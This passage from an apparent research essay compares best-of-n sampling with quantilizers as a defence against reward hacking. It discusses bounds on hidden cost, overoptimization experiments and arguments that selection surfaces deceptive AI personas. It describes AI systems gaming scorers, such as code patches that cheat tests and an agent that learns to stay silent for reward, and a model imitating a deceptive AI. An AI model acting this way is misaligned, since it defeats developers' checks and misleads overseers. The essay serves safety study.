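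Since n appears only in the last term, extra draws can only improve the guarantee. In this sense, they write, the method provably eliminates reward hacking, meaning the selection of outputs that exploit the scorer. But M·ε stays the same however large n is, so some reward hacking can remain. In the patch example, the top-1% rule returns a cheat 10% of the time, no matter how many patches it draws.

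They also state that the finite-sample method is within 1/n of the exact quantilizer in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two rules give to any set of outputs. The 1/n bound holds for the win rate but not for the distribution. With n = M = 100, the method is best-of-100, and the distance is 0.37 because best-of-100 has a 37% chance of returning an output from outside the top 1%.

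Treating all outputs in the top slice equally is useful in itself. Sriraman and Block compare their quantilizer with a rule that weights each output by how far its score exceeds a threshold. In their example, most outputs are mediocre, some are good, and a very rare one is the worst of all but gets the highest score. The quantilizer raises the probability of the good outputs and the rare one by the same factor, while the weighted rule raises the rare one's more because its score is higher. They prove that in examples like this, the weighted rule's regret can exceed the quantilizer's by any constant factor, even with the best threshold.

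Despite this, they expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method wherever a developer doesn't need performance not to degrade as n grows. Their own rule still requires someone to tune M.

### Best-of-100 against a quantilizer at equal strength

The previous section matched best-of-n with a quantilizer that has the same multiplier but selects harder. Matching them on average rank or on KL divergence gives a different picture. Best-of-100 has a multiplier of 100, an average rank of 0.990 and a KL divergence of 3.6 nats throughout:

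| Quantity held equal | Quantilizer's q | Quantilizer's average rank | Quantilizer's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1% | 0.995 | 100 |
| Average rank | 1.98% | 0.990 | 50.5 |
| KL divergence | 2.69% | 0.987 | 37 |

A quantilizer's average rank is 1 − q/2 and its KL divergence is log(1/q), so the figures generalize to any n. A quantilizer with the same average rank as best-of-n has a multiplier of (n + 1)/2, about half that of best-of-n. One with the same KL divergence has a multiplier slightly more than n/e, or roughly 37% of best-of-n's.

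In the patch example, best-of-100 returns a cheat 9.5% of the time. The quantilizer with the same average rank does so 5% of the time, and the one with the same KL divergence does so 3.7% of the time. Average rank seems the fairest basis for comparison, because the developer selects to get a higher-ranked output. On that basis, best-of-n has about twice the worst-case risk for the same benefit.

A developer can get part of this advantage without an exact quantilizer. Sriraman and Block calculate that the average rank under top-k-of-n selection is 1 − (k + 1)/(2(n + 1)). A random pick from the best 2 of 151 draws therefore has the same average rank as best-of-100, with a multiplier of 75.5. A random pick from the best 10 of 555 also has that average rank, with a multiplier of 55.5. Compared with best-of-100, the 2-of-151 option takes about 50% more samples and reduces the worst-case harm by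 about a quarter.

The comparison at equal KL divergence is harder to interpret because best-of-n has the higher average rank, 0.990 against 0.987. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* explains this result. When scores are continuous, the average rank equals the win rate against the base model, as judged by the scorer. Among all rules with a given KL divergence, the one with the highest win rate has a density at rank u proportional to e^(cu) for some constant c. Best-of-n has a density proportional to uⁿ⁻¹, which is almost identical to that curve near the top of the ranking.

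The difference in win rate is largest at n = 2, where it is still less than one percentage point. At n = 100, the optimal rule has c ≈ 101, and the difference is less than one in a million. The optimal rule's multiplier is about 101, slightly above that of best-of-100, so the best rule by this standard is no safer in the worst case.

The best shape depends on the standard. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so raising an output's ratio from 50 to 100 adds only 0.7 nats per unit of probability. Under KL, the ratio should therefore rise gradually all the way to the highest-ranked outputs. The worst-case multiplier depends only on the peak ratio. If the peak is 50, a rule can raise every other high-ranked output to 50 without making the worst case any worse, so the best shape is flat with a sharp edge.

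A developer worried about rare disasters should therefore give little weight to the optimality of best-of-n for win rate against KL divergence. *BoNBoN Alignment* trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on dialogue and summarization tasks using several methods, and the results suggest that KL divergence can miss even ordinary side effects. When tuned to roughly match the win rate of a model trained to imitate best-of-8, some of the standard methods nearly doubled the average length of the answers, and the estimated KL divergence did not reflect the large differences in length. The experiments used an off-the-shelf reward model in place of true preferences, so they could not detect harms which that reward model overlooks.

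### Whether to discard the top draws

If the most extreme outputs are the most suspect, a selection rule could discard them and choose from the next ones down. AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* favours this idea for quantilizers, but adds that a proof would need many extra assumptions about the scores or the base distribution.

The simplest version for best-of-n is to return the runner-up. The second-highest of n draws has density n(n − 1)·uⁿ⁻²·(1 − u) at rank u. For n = 100, this density is zero at the top and peaks at 37 near rank 0.99, so discarding the highest draw cuts the multiplier from 100 to 37. Some of that reduction comes from selecting less strongly. The runner-up has an average rank of 0.980, and a quantilizer with the same average rank has a multiplier of only 25. By the worst-case standard, returning the runner-up is better than returning the winner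 but worse than quantilizing.

Choosing the runner-up does better when the harm is at the very top. In the patch example, the runner-up of 100 is a cheat only if the batch contains at least two, which happens 0.46% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the winner. But this protection weakens as n grows. Among 10,000 patches there are usually about ten cheats, and the runner-up is one of them 99.95% of the time.

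Discarding a fixed share of the top-scoring draws solves that problem. Suppose the developer draws 10,000 patches, discards the best 100 and picks at random from the next 100. The cheats are all among the discarded patches, so users practically never receive one. Suppose instead that 1.5% of patches are honest and outscore every cheat. The cheats then fall in the second group of 100, and this rule returns one about 10% of the time, while a random pick from the best 100 never does. Both rules have the same multiplier of 100, but the rule that discards the top has the lower average score. Discarding the top helps only a developer who has reason to believe that the scorer's worst errors are concentrated there.

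A developer who knew exactly how the scorer's errors were distributed could calculate the best rank and always take the output at that rank. But the calculation can be sensitive to small mistakes about the distribution, and always taking the same output gives up the bound on expected cost.

A less aggressive option is to pick an output from the batch at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the top score is increasingly likely to be an overestimate as n grows, and that picking at random in this way helps only modestly.

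### The argument that a quantilizer is also a limited maximizer

One critic argues that a quantilizer is itself just a maximizer on a budget. The critic claims that a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that must describe its chosen strategy in log₂(1/q) bits, or 6.6 bits for q = 1%. If so, quantilizing amounts to restricting how much an AI system can output, an approach that, according to the critic, safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

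Suppose that a strategy chosen at random carries out any particular b-bit plan with probability about 2⁻ᵇ. Strategies at least as good as the best b-bit plan then make up at least that share of the base distribution, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ᵇ does at least as well as the plan. Conversely, suppose that a pseudorandom generator produces a long list of strategies from the base distribution. About one in 2ᵇ of them falls in the top 2⁻ᵇ, so the first few multiples of 2ᵇ entries almost certainly include one. An optimizer can identify it by its position in the list, which takes about b bits plus a constant.

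The second half almost describes best-of-n. Choosing one of 100 draws takes 6.6 bits, and choosing one of 10,000 takes 13.3. The number of bits is a reasonable measure of how much selection either method does.

However, the equivalence applies only to the proxy score, and two systems with equal scores can differ in expected harm. An optimizer that searches one fixed list returns the same winner every time, and the base distribution's average harm puts no limit on the harm from that winner. Best-of-n draws new samples for each use, so its expected harm is at most n times the base distribution's average.

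The other reply is that a quantilizer can use any base distribution, and the effect of a given number of bits of selection depends heavily on which one it uses. Suppose people steer a robot by remote control to make coffee and succeed about half the time. A model trained to imitate them, with selection of the top 25% of its attempts, would make coffee more reliably than they did. Even if a very capable optimizer did the selecting, it would contribute only two bits, which would choose among things a person might have done. If the base were random motor commands, almost every attempt would just make the robot twitch, and two bits of selection would achieve nothing. Getting coffee that way would take an extremely small q, which would make the multiplier of 1/q so large that the bound would give no useful assurance about what else the robot did.

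## The view that everything depends on the base distribution

People who hold the third view accept that best-of-n resembles a quantilizer but think the resemblance matters little, because both rules guarantee only that expected hidden cost is at most some multiple of the base distribution's. For a comparable amount of selection, the worst-case multipliers of the two rules differ by a factor of less than three, as the previous section showed, while the expected hidden costs of two base distributions can differ by a factor of thousands.

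Suppose a developer will accept one disaster in 10,000 uses. If the model produces a disaster once in a million draws, the bound allows n up to 100. If it produces one in 100,000 draws, the bound allows n up to 10. If it produces one in 1,000, even a single draw is too dangerous, and neither rule's guarantee helps.

Switching between best-of-n and a quantilizer changes little even when the harmful outputs are the highest-ranked ones. With q = 1/n, the chance that best-of-n returns an output from any given top slice of the base distribution is between 63% and 100% of the quantilizer's chance.

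### Jermyn's argument that power and danger rise together

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn starts from the problem that nobody knows how to write down a trusted base distribution. The natural substitute is a language model trained on human writing, with a prompt that describes a good person attempting the task. Even then, the model might portray someone who isn't good but thinks they are.

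With one draw, such a system is about as safe and as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are rare under the base distribution. More draws reach rarer outputs. On a biology task, the model might portray a more capable biologist than any now alive, or one of today's extremely capable biologists having the best insight of their life. It might also portray a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. The human characters get riskier too, since a very capable biologist could invent something useful that also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

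As the developer raises the quality bar, the deceptive character could quickly come to account for a larger share of the outputs that clear it. Suppose the character writes one output in 100,000, and its outputs clear any bar the developer sets. By Bayes' rule, if 10% of the other outputs clear the bar, about one in 10,000 of the outputs above it is deceptive. If 0.1% of the others clear it, the share is about 1%, and if only 0.001% do, the share is half.

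*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the same point with chess. An exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a program by 2022. The paper predicts that the problem will grow as AI systems improve and more of their writing enters the training data. It also argues that a model could imitate a malign superintelligence without examples of one, as long as it can infer that such a system could exist and guess what it would write.

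That paper is mainly about selecting through the prompt, which works even when n is 1. If the model treats the prompt as evidence about the author, a request for one-in-a-million quality can make some authors up to a million times as likely. A developer who counts only the draws would miss this selection.

Jermyn's conclusion that danger rises with power holds for the guarantee, but the actual danger depends on where the harmful outputs rank. Suppose 2% of outputs are harmful. If they all score highest, best-of-10 returns one 18% of the time. If they are spread evenly through the ranking, it still returns one 2% of the time, and if they all score lowest, it practically never does.

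Taylor proposed a variant called targeted-impact quantilization, which MIRI describes as requiring low impact only within a restricted domain. It was meant to give more of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in cost. Jermyn could not see where the improvement came from, because the resulting algorithm looked the same.

### Replies to Jermyn

One reply to the essay objected to the comparison, arguing that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than optimizers that don't sample from a generative model, rather than safer than the model itself. This holds when the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. A program that searches every possible patch for the highest test score could return one that no programmer would ever write. Best-of-100 can make a patch at most 100 times more likely than it is under the generative model, while the exhaustive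 search has no such limit.

The same commenter thought the statistical trade-off between safety and filtering mattered less than the possibility that the training distribution isn't safe. The computation required (about 1,000 draws for ten bits of selection and about a million for twenty) worried them more than the trade-off, but they suggested that a developer might avoid it by training a second model on the selected outputs.

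Another commenter proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that its "pretty good" biology research gradually improves, and then asking only for that. Jermyn preferred this to asking directly for superhuman work but did not find it very comforting, since a continuous path could lead from an average human to a very dangerous model. Each round also creates a new base distribution, so a bound relative to the latest model gives little assurance relative to the original one.

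### What a safe base distribution means

Both bounds require a base distribution with a low expected hidden cost. Carey calls demonstrations k-adequate if their average hidden reward is at least −k. Hidden reward is all the value that the proxy score leaves out, with harms counted as negative. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the explicit goal only if they demonstrate it properly.

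Outputs can look normal without meeting this condition. Suppose one model makes a small mistake in 10% of its outputs, and each mistake does 1 unit of harm. Another model's outputs look perfect, except that one in a million does 10 million units of harm. The expected harm per output is 0.1 units for the first model and 10 for the second, so the model that looks better is 100 times as harmful on average.

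A developer has to inspect a very large sample of outputs to show that disasters are rare. If N outputs contain no disaster, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N. To show that best-of-100 causes a disaster in at most one use in 10,000, the developer must show that the base rate is at most one in a million, which takes about three million clean outputs. The inspectors also have to recognize harm that, by definition, the score misses.

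MIRI's examples depend on this condition. A system whose goal is to reduce cancer deaths could do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose that plan if it is very rare in the base distribution, but nothing else in the rule excludes it.

### Human actions, pretrained models and further training

There is more reason to trust human actions than any other base distribution, but they may not vary enough. A very good predictor might give a person's most likely choice a probability of 99.99%. Best-of-100 and a 1% quantilizer would both return that choice at least 99% of the time, whatever the scores. One suggested remedy is to vary the circumstances, such as the order of the options or what the person was just thinking about, and pool the predicted choices. But some variations would make the choices worse. Changing the temperature of the room, for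 example, would distort a decision about whether to wear a jacket.

A pretrained language model produces varied outputs, but it only approximates the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a careful predictor has to give some probability to actions the person it imitates would never take, because its data cannot rule them out.

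Training barely penalizes this error. Suppose people never take a certain harmful action, and the model gives it a probability of one in a million. Pretraining minimizes the KL divergence of human behaviour from the model, and the error adds only about a millionth of a nat. To compare a selection rule S with human behaviour H, we multiply two density ratios:

S(a)/H(a) = (S(a)/B(a)) · (B(a)/H(a))

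Best-of-n and the quantilizer both cap the ratio of an action's probability after selection to its probability under the base model. The ratio of the base model's probability to the human probability is infinite here, so neither rule can bound expected harm by a multiple of the human level. If the model gave every action at most twice its human probability, expected harm under best-of-n would be at most 2n times the human level.

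Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized predictor that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis, with more weight on shorter ones. One hypothesis is that the person behaves normally until some simple event first happens, then starts maximizing a particular reward. Past data cannot be evidence against this hypothesis, because the event has never happened. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to describe, such hypotheses keep at least 2^−Δ of the predictor's weight, regardless of the amount of data.

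Best-of-n would need roughly 2^Δ draws to find that behaviour. With 10,000 draws it can reach behaviours that take about 13 bits, but a program that plans how to maximize a reward probably takes far more. The theorem is therefore a greater concern for reinforcement learning, which can raise a behaviour's probability by much larger factors.

Simpler bad behaviour can emerge even when divergence from the base model is limited. Using the Mixtral base model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited its KL divergence from the base model to 20 nats per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent moved partway towards silence. Best-of-22,000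 has a KL divergence of about 9 nats, so selection from a very large batch could depart from the base model by a similar amount, although the experiment did not test best-of-n.

Cohen and colleagues' proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability found in any plausible model of the person, and assigns the remaining probability to asking for help. With high confidence, it never makes an action more likely than the person does. If asking for help does no harm, the counting argument then limits the expected harm from best-of-n to n times the person's. They had no practical way to compute the imitator.

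A pretrained model also imitates the people and fictional characters in its training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" to mean the resulting mix of good and bad behaviour for a given persona. Adding synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems to the training data changed this prior, cutting misaligned choices from 45% to 9% in scenarios designed to elicit them.

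Most models in use are trained further after pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, further training could make Jermyn's deceptive character rarer and so produce a safer base distribution than pretraining alone.

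But reinforcement learning breaks the assumption that selection starts from an unselected distribution. Training with a KL penalty weights outputs exponentially by reward, so when the penalty weight is 1, an output whose reward is 10 points higher than another's becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to it than before training. Best-of-10 can then multiply its probability by up to 10. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also notes that best-of-n optimizes an imperfect proxy at deployment after training has already done so. The bound still holds relative to the trained model, but the developer has to measure that model's expected cost rather than rely on a low cost for human writing or the pretrained model.

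### Carey's analysis by range of hidden reward

A low average hidden cost is also not enough if large benefits offset large harms in the average. Carey asks which rule has the best guaranteed performance for different ranges of hidden reward, given only that the base distribution's average hidden reward is at least −k.

If harms are unlimited but there are no hidden benefits, Taylor's result applies and quantilizing gives the best guarantee.

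If harms are limited but benefits are not, the worst case puts the maximum harm on every action the rule favours and a huge benefit on one it neglects, which keeps the base distribution's average acceptable. A quantilizer that never picks the neglected action causes the maximum harm, just as a maximizer does, but gets a lower proxy score. The best guarantee comes from either maximizing or imitating the base distribution, depending on how large the maximum harm is.

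If hidden harms and hidden benefits are both unlimited, any departure from the base distribution can be disastrous. In the ten-action example from the first section, suppose the top action has a hidden harm of L and the bottom action has a hidden benefit of L, so that they cancel under the base distribution. Best-of-2 picks the top action 19% of the time and the bottom one 1% of the time, for an average hidden reward of −0.18L. A 0.5-quantilizer picks the top action 20% of the time and never picks the bottom one, for an average of −0.2L. Since L can be any size, the expected harm has no upper limit under either rule.

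Here are the guaranteed values for the ten actions with k = 1:

| Rule | Unlimited harms, no benefits | Harms up to 3, unlimited benefits | Harms up to 8, unlimited benefits | Both unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Best-of-2 | 5.25 | 4.35 | −0.15 | None |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 6 | 5 | 0 | None |
| Maximizer | 0 | 7 | 2 | None |

Best-of-2 and the quantilizer beat both imitation and maximization only in the first column. Carey's last theorem covers every rule that differs from the base distribution, so when both harms and benefits are unlimited, it rules out a guarantee for best-of-n at any n above 1.

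Treating the hidden term as purely harmful is most plausible for a narrow task where a modest improvement on human performance is enough. This assumption also requires that the proxy score and the demonstrations together cover everything important, and that selection not make large unseen benefits rarer.

### Butterfly effects

The last condition may fail even for ordinary actions. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Taylor's explanation is the butterfly effect, in which a trivial choice, such as when to leave the house, may eventually have enormous consequences. People cannot foresee these consequences, so the good and bad ones roughly cancel over many choices. A very capable system might foresee some of them, and its selection could keep most of the harms while losing the benefits.

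Suppose each action has a hidden effect of either +1 million or −1 million, with equal probability under the base distribution. If the proxy score is unrelated to these effects, the average effect is zero both before and after selection. But suppose that 51% of the actions throughout the top 5% by proxy score are harmful. A 1% quantilizer then has an average hidden effect of −20,000, and best-of-100 has one of about −19,900. Under either rule, a slight correlation between score and harm is enough to make selection from a base that is harmless on average very harmful.

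If only harms count as costs, the bound holds again but is useless. The base distribution's expected cost is then 500,000 per action, and the bound is a hundred times that, far more than the cost of the worst possible action.

### When every high-scoring action is costly

Even with a good base distribution, there may be no safe way to get a high score. Suppose one of the tests for a software patch is wrong, so a patch can pass them all only by cheating. Stronger selection then makes cheating more likely. Neither best-of-n nor a quantilizer can fix this, because the error is in the score.

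When good honest patches do exist, the amount of selection still has to be right. Suppose 0.1% of patches cheat and score highest, the next 5% are honest and good, and the rest are mediocre:

| Rule | Mediocre | Good and honest | Cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-5 | 77% | 22.5% | 0.5% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/5 | 74.5% | 25% | 0.5% |
| Best-of-30 | 21% | 76% | 3% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/30 | 0% | 97% | 3% |
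| Best-of-3,000 | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/3,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Both rules are too lenient at 5 and far too strict at 3,000. A variant of the quantilizer picks at random from all actions that score within a set percentage of the maximum. This variant is less likely to return a mediocre action, but if only cheats score close to the maximum, it always returns a cheat.

A developer can sometimes change the task so that a safe, high-scoring action exists. In one proposal, an AI system has to make a single paperclip. Its score is capped at the value of one paperclip, and its designers give it simple machinery for melting and bending steel. Because people can see that this machinery is enough for the job, they have good reason to expect that many safe plans score close to the maximum. A rule that picks at random among high-scoring plans would then probably choose a safe one.

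## Whether true quality falls as n grows

A larger batch gives the scorer more good answers to choose from, but also more answers that it overrates. When the overrated answers win, true quality falls even though the proxy score keeps rising. This effect, called overoptimization, is the main evidence for calling best-of-n a maximizer. Experiments have found it repeatedly, though not with every scorer. It also happens with quantilizers, and it doesn't violate the bound on expected hidden cost.

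### The gold reward experiments of 2022

Human ratings are too expensive to collect for thousands of answers per prompt, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They called its score the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and recorded the gold reward of the selected answers.

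The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, they fitted the gain over the base model with

R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how fast overoptimization cancels it. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up when they tested it on batches of up to 60,000.

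The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of n, true quality falls slowly as n increases. If true quality peaked at n = 54, where KL is about 3 nats, best-of-60,000 would still keep about a third of the peak gain, and the gain would reach zero at around n = 440,000.

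More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments gave no explicit law for the effect of dataset size. Using a larger model to write the answers made little difference to where the peak came.

Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, true quality still rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn to score longer answers higher and continue to do so after extra length stops helping.

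### Lost quality and added cost

A fall in true quality is easily mistaken for a failure of the bound, but the bound limits hidden cost, and quality can fall without raising it. Suppose one patch in 1,000 does nothing, but a bug in the tests gives it the top score. Best-of-10,000 then almost always returns a useless patch. Quality collapses, but the hidden cost doesn't rise if a useless patch does no harm.

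Average quality can also rise as n grows, even while disasters become more likely. As an earlier section showed, best-of-100 can raise the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in 10,000, which is still so rare that the average could rise throughout.

We can also count poor quality as the cost. Suppose a base model gets 80% of problems right, and a wrong answer has a cost of 1. The base cost is 0.2, so at n = 5 the bound allows a cost of 1, which means every answer could be wrong. At n = 5 or above, then, the bound doesn't limit how far accuracy can fall. It is informative only about harms that are rare under the base distribution.

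The bound is a theorem, so an experiment that seemed to violate it would have broken one of its assumptions, for example by drawing from a different distribution. An experiment could still show how close real selection comes to the bound, but it would have to count rare harms. The gold reward is a single measure of quality from a model with its own flaws, so the 2022 experiments couldn't detect an answer that both reward models scored highly but people would find harmful.

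The worst-case harm also grows much faster with N than the possible gain in quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that if true quality is normally distributed, even a perfect scorer's choice from N draws is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the base average. Between N = 100 and N = 10,000, this limit rises from 3.0 to 4.3, while the worst-case multiplier on hidden cost rises from 100 to 10,000.

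### Accuracy on maths problems

Researchers can check answers to maths problems directly, so they don't need a simulated gold reward. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems with about 1,000 test questions. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question from each base model, then repeatedly drew smaller batches from this pool and used a reward model to pick one answer from each batch.

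With OASST, the smallest of the four reward models, accuracy first improved and then fell as N grew. These are the changes in accuracy at N = 8,192, as a percentage of the base model's own accuracy:

| Base model | OASST (1.4B) | GEMMA-RM (2B) | LLAMA-RM (3B) | ARMO-RM (about 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
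| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |

Best-of-8,192 left every base model worse off than a single answer with no selection when OASST was the scorer, but clearly better off with the two largest reward models. These gains don't rule out a higher peak at a smaller n, although Huang and colleagues found some combinations in which accuracy kept rising.

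These experiments show little about rare harm. The pool for each base model held about 20 million answers, enough to contain around 20 examples of a one-in-a-million event, but the scoring recorded only whether the final answer was right.

### The square-root bound and pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues also prove how much quality best-of-N can lose. Let e(y) be the scorer's error on output y, let ε² be the average squared error under the base distribution, and let w(y) be the density ratio. The average error on the outputs that best-of-N returns then satisfies

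E_S[|e|] = E_B[w·|e|] ≤ √(E_B[w²]·ε²) ≤ √(N·ε²)

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because E_B[w²] equals E_S[w], and w is at most N. The cap on w therefore limits the damage from scoring errors as well as hidden cost. The full bound on the loss relative to some good policy adds a term because a small batch may contain no good answer. This term shrinks as N grows.

The √(N·ε²) term is provably unavoidable in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and ε² is 0.0001. The scorer might overrate 1% of outputs by 0.1 each. If these outputs score highest, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time and loses √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.1 each time. The same ε² could instead come from an error of 1 on one output in 10,000, which would be far more damaging at N = 10,000.

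The worst case is different for each N, so the theorem doesn't imply that every imperfect scorer eventually makes best-of-N worse. A scorer whose errors are all among low-ranked outputs doesn't reduce true quality at any N. But a developer who knows only the scorer's average squared error can't rule out a fall in true quality.

Their alternative is a form of pessimism, meaning that the rule avoids relying heavily on scores that may be wrong. It gives each output the density ratio

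w(y) = max(0, (score(y) − λ)/β)

The developer sets β, and the algorithm estimates the cutoff λ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It then draws outputs and accepts each with a probability proportional to the ratio w. If scores are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, β = 0.0002 puts the cutoff at 0.98, and w rises linearly from 0 at the cutoff to 100 at a score of 1. The maximum stays at 100 however many outputs the algorithm draws, as it does for a 1% quantilizer.

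Sriraman and Block found that this pessimistic rule had a lower win rate than a quantilizer. In the GSM8K tests, it turned the losses with OASST into gains of between 0.3% and 5.2%, but with ARMO-RM on Mistral-7B it gained 53%, compared with 64% for plain best-of-N. Huang and colleagues' comparison also favoured pessimism, because they used the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192.

### Soft best-of-n

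The previous sections mentioned choosing from the batch at random, with better chances for higher scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of this called soft best-of-n, which returns draw i with probability proportional to e^(λ·rᵢ), where rᵢ is the draw's proxy score. At λ = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n.

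By the counting argument, the multiplier is at most n for any λ. If the scores are ranks and λ stays fixed, the multiplier also approaches λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) as n grows. With λ = 100 this limit is about 100, so once n is large, extra draws add almost no risk.

Another of their methods, best-of-Poisson, is best-of-n with a random batch size, equal to 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. Its density ratio at the top of the ranking is μ + 1, the average number of draws.

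Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt and designed a proxy that agreed with the true reward except in its top few percent, where a higher score meant a worse answer. Even when only the top 5% was affected, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ scored about 10% higher than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards. They then trained small proxies on labels from a gold reward model, some with a quarter of the labels corrupted. In some runs, though not all, the gold reward rose and then fell as n grew. In those runs, soft best-of-n reached the peak without the later fall. When a proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, it was best not to select at all.

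Both results depend on choosing λ well. HedgeTune, the method for tuning λ, needs a sample of true rewards, so it can't protect against a harm that nobody has measured.

The method also relies on a theorem that expected true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose quality is 0.5 up to rank 0.9, 1 from there to 0.999, 0 from there to 0.99999, and 1 above that. Expected quality is 0.55 at n = 1, 0.95 at n = 30, 0.10 at n = 10,000 and nearly 1 at n = 1,000,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. Without that assumption, a developer who finds one peak can't infer what happens at a much larger n.

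### Why quantilizers overoptimize too

The four figures in the last example come from a standard formula, which also appears in *Whether or Where?*. If Q(u) is the average true quality of outputs at rank u, the expected true quality of best-of-n is

Vₙ = ∫ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

For a q-quantilizer, expected true quality is the average of Q over the top fraction q of outputs. If the highest-ranked outputs are bad, this average falls as q shrinks.

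*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. One of its results is that overoptimization can occur when scores are normally distributed and those of wrong answers vary a lot. Suppose half of all answers are correct. Correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. A quantilizer then does as follows:

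| Cutoff score | Fraction kept (q) | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 62% |
| 2 | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 6% |

The scorer is right on average, but most very high scores go to wrong answers because the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1.2% does far worse than no selection.

Best-of-n must behave similarly, because it is a quantilizer with a random q. Given the score of the runner-up among the n draws, the winner is a random draw from the base outputs that score higher, which is what a quantilizer with its cutoff at that score would produce. The resulting q averages 2/(n + 1), and 1/q averages exactly n, the same as the worst-case multiplier.

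The expected true quality of best-of-n is therefore a weighted average of the expected true quality that quantilizers with different q would achieve, so it can't exceed that of the best one. The same is true of soft best-of-n and of Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule, since any rule that never favours a lower rank over a higher one is a mixture of quantilizers.

Gao, Huang and Khalaf and their colleagues compared best-of-n with other methods, but not with a random draw from the top fraction. We can calculate what that comparison would give in a simple case. Suppose quality equals rank up to 0.95 and then falls in a straight line to 0 at the very top. These are the results when both rules have the same average rank:

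| Best-of-n | Quantilizer's q | Quality, best-of-n | Quality, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 100% | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| n = 3 | 50% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| n = 6 | 29% | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| n = 9 | 20% | 0.70 | 0.775 |
| n = 30 | 6.5% | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| n = 100 | 2% | 0.19 | 0.19 |

True quality peaks higher and later under a quantilizer than under best-of-n, because the quantilizer's sharp cutoff lets it take more from the good ranks just below the bad ones. But quality falls just as far when the developer selects too hard. A quantilizer protects quality only if the developer chooses q well, and the safety bound doesn't help with that choice.

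### Carey's experiments with quantilizers

Direct tests of quantilizers are rare. The main one is Carey's experiment on three simulated control tasks, described in the first section. Carey trained networks to imitate only the top-scoring 50%, 25%, 10% or 1% of recorded human games, and compared them with plain imitation and an ordinary reinforcement learner.

One task was to drive a car out of a valley as fast as possible, with a proxy that rewarded being far to the right. The reinforcement learner parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. In the pinball task, the proxy was the game score, and the hidden penalty was for time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, which earns points indefinitely. The third was the hopper task, with about 3,800 recorded games.

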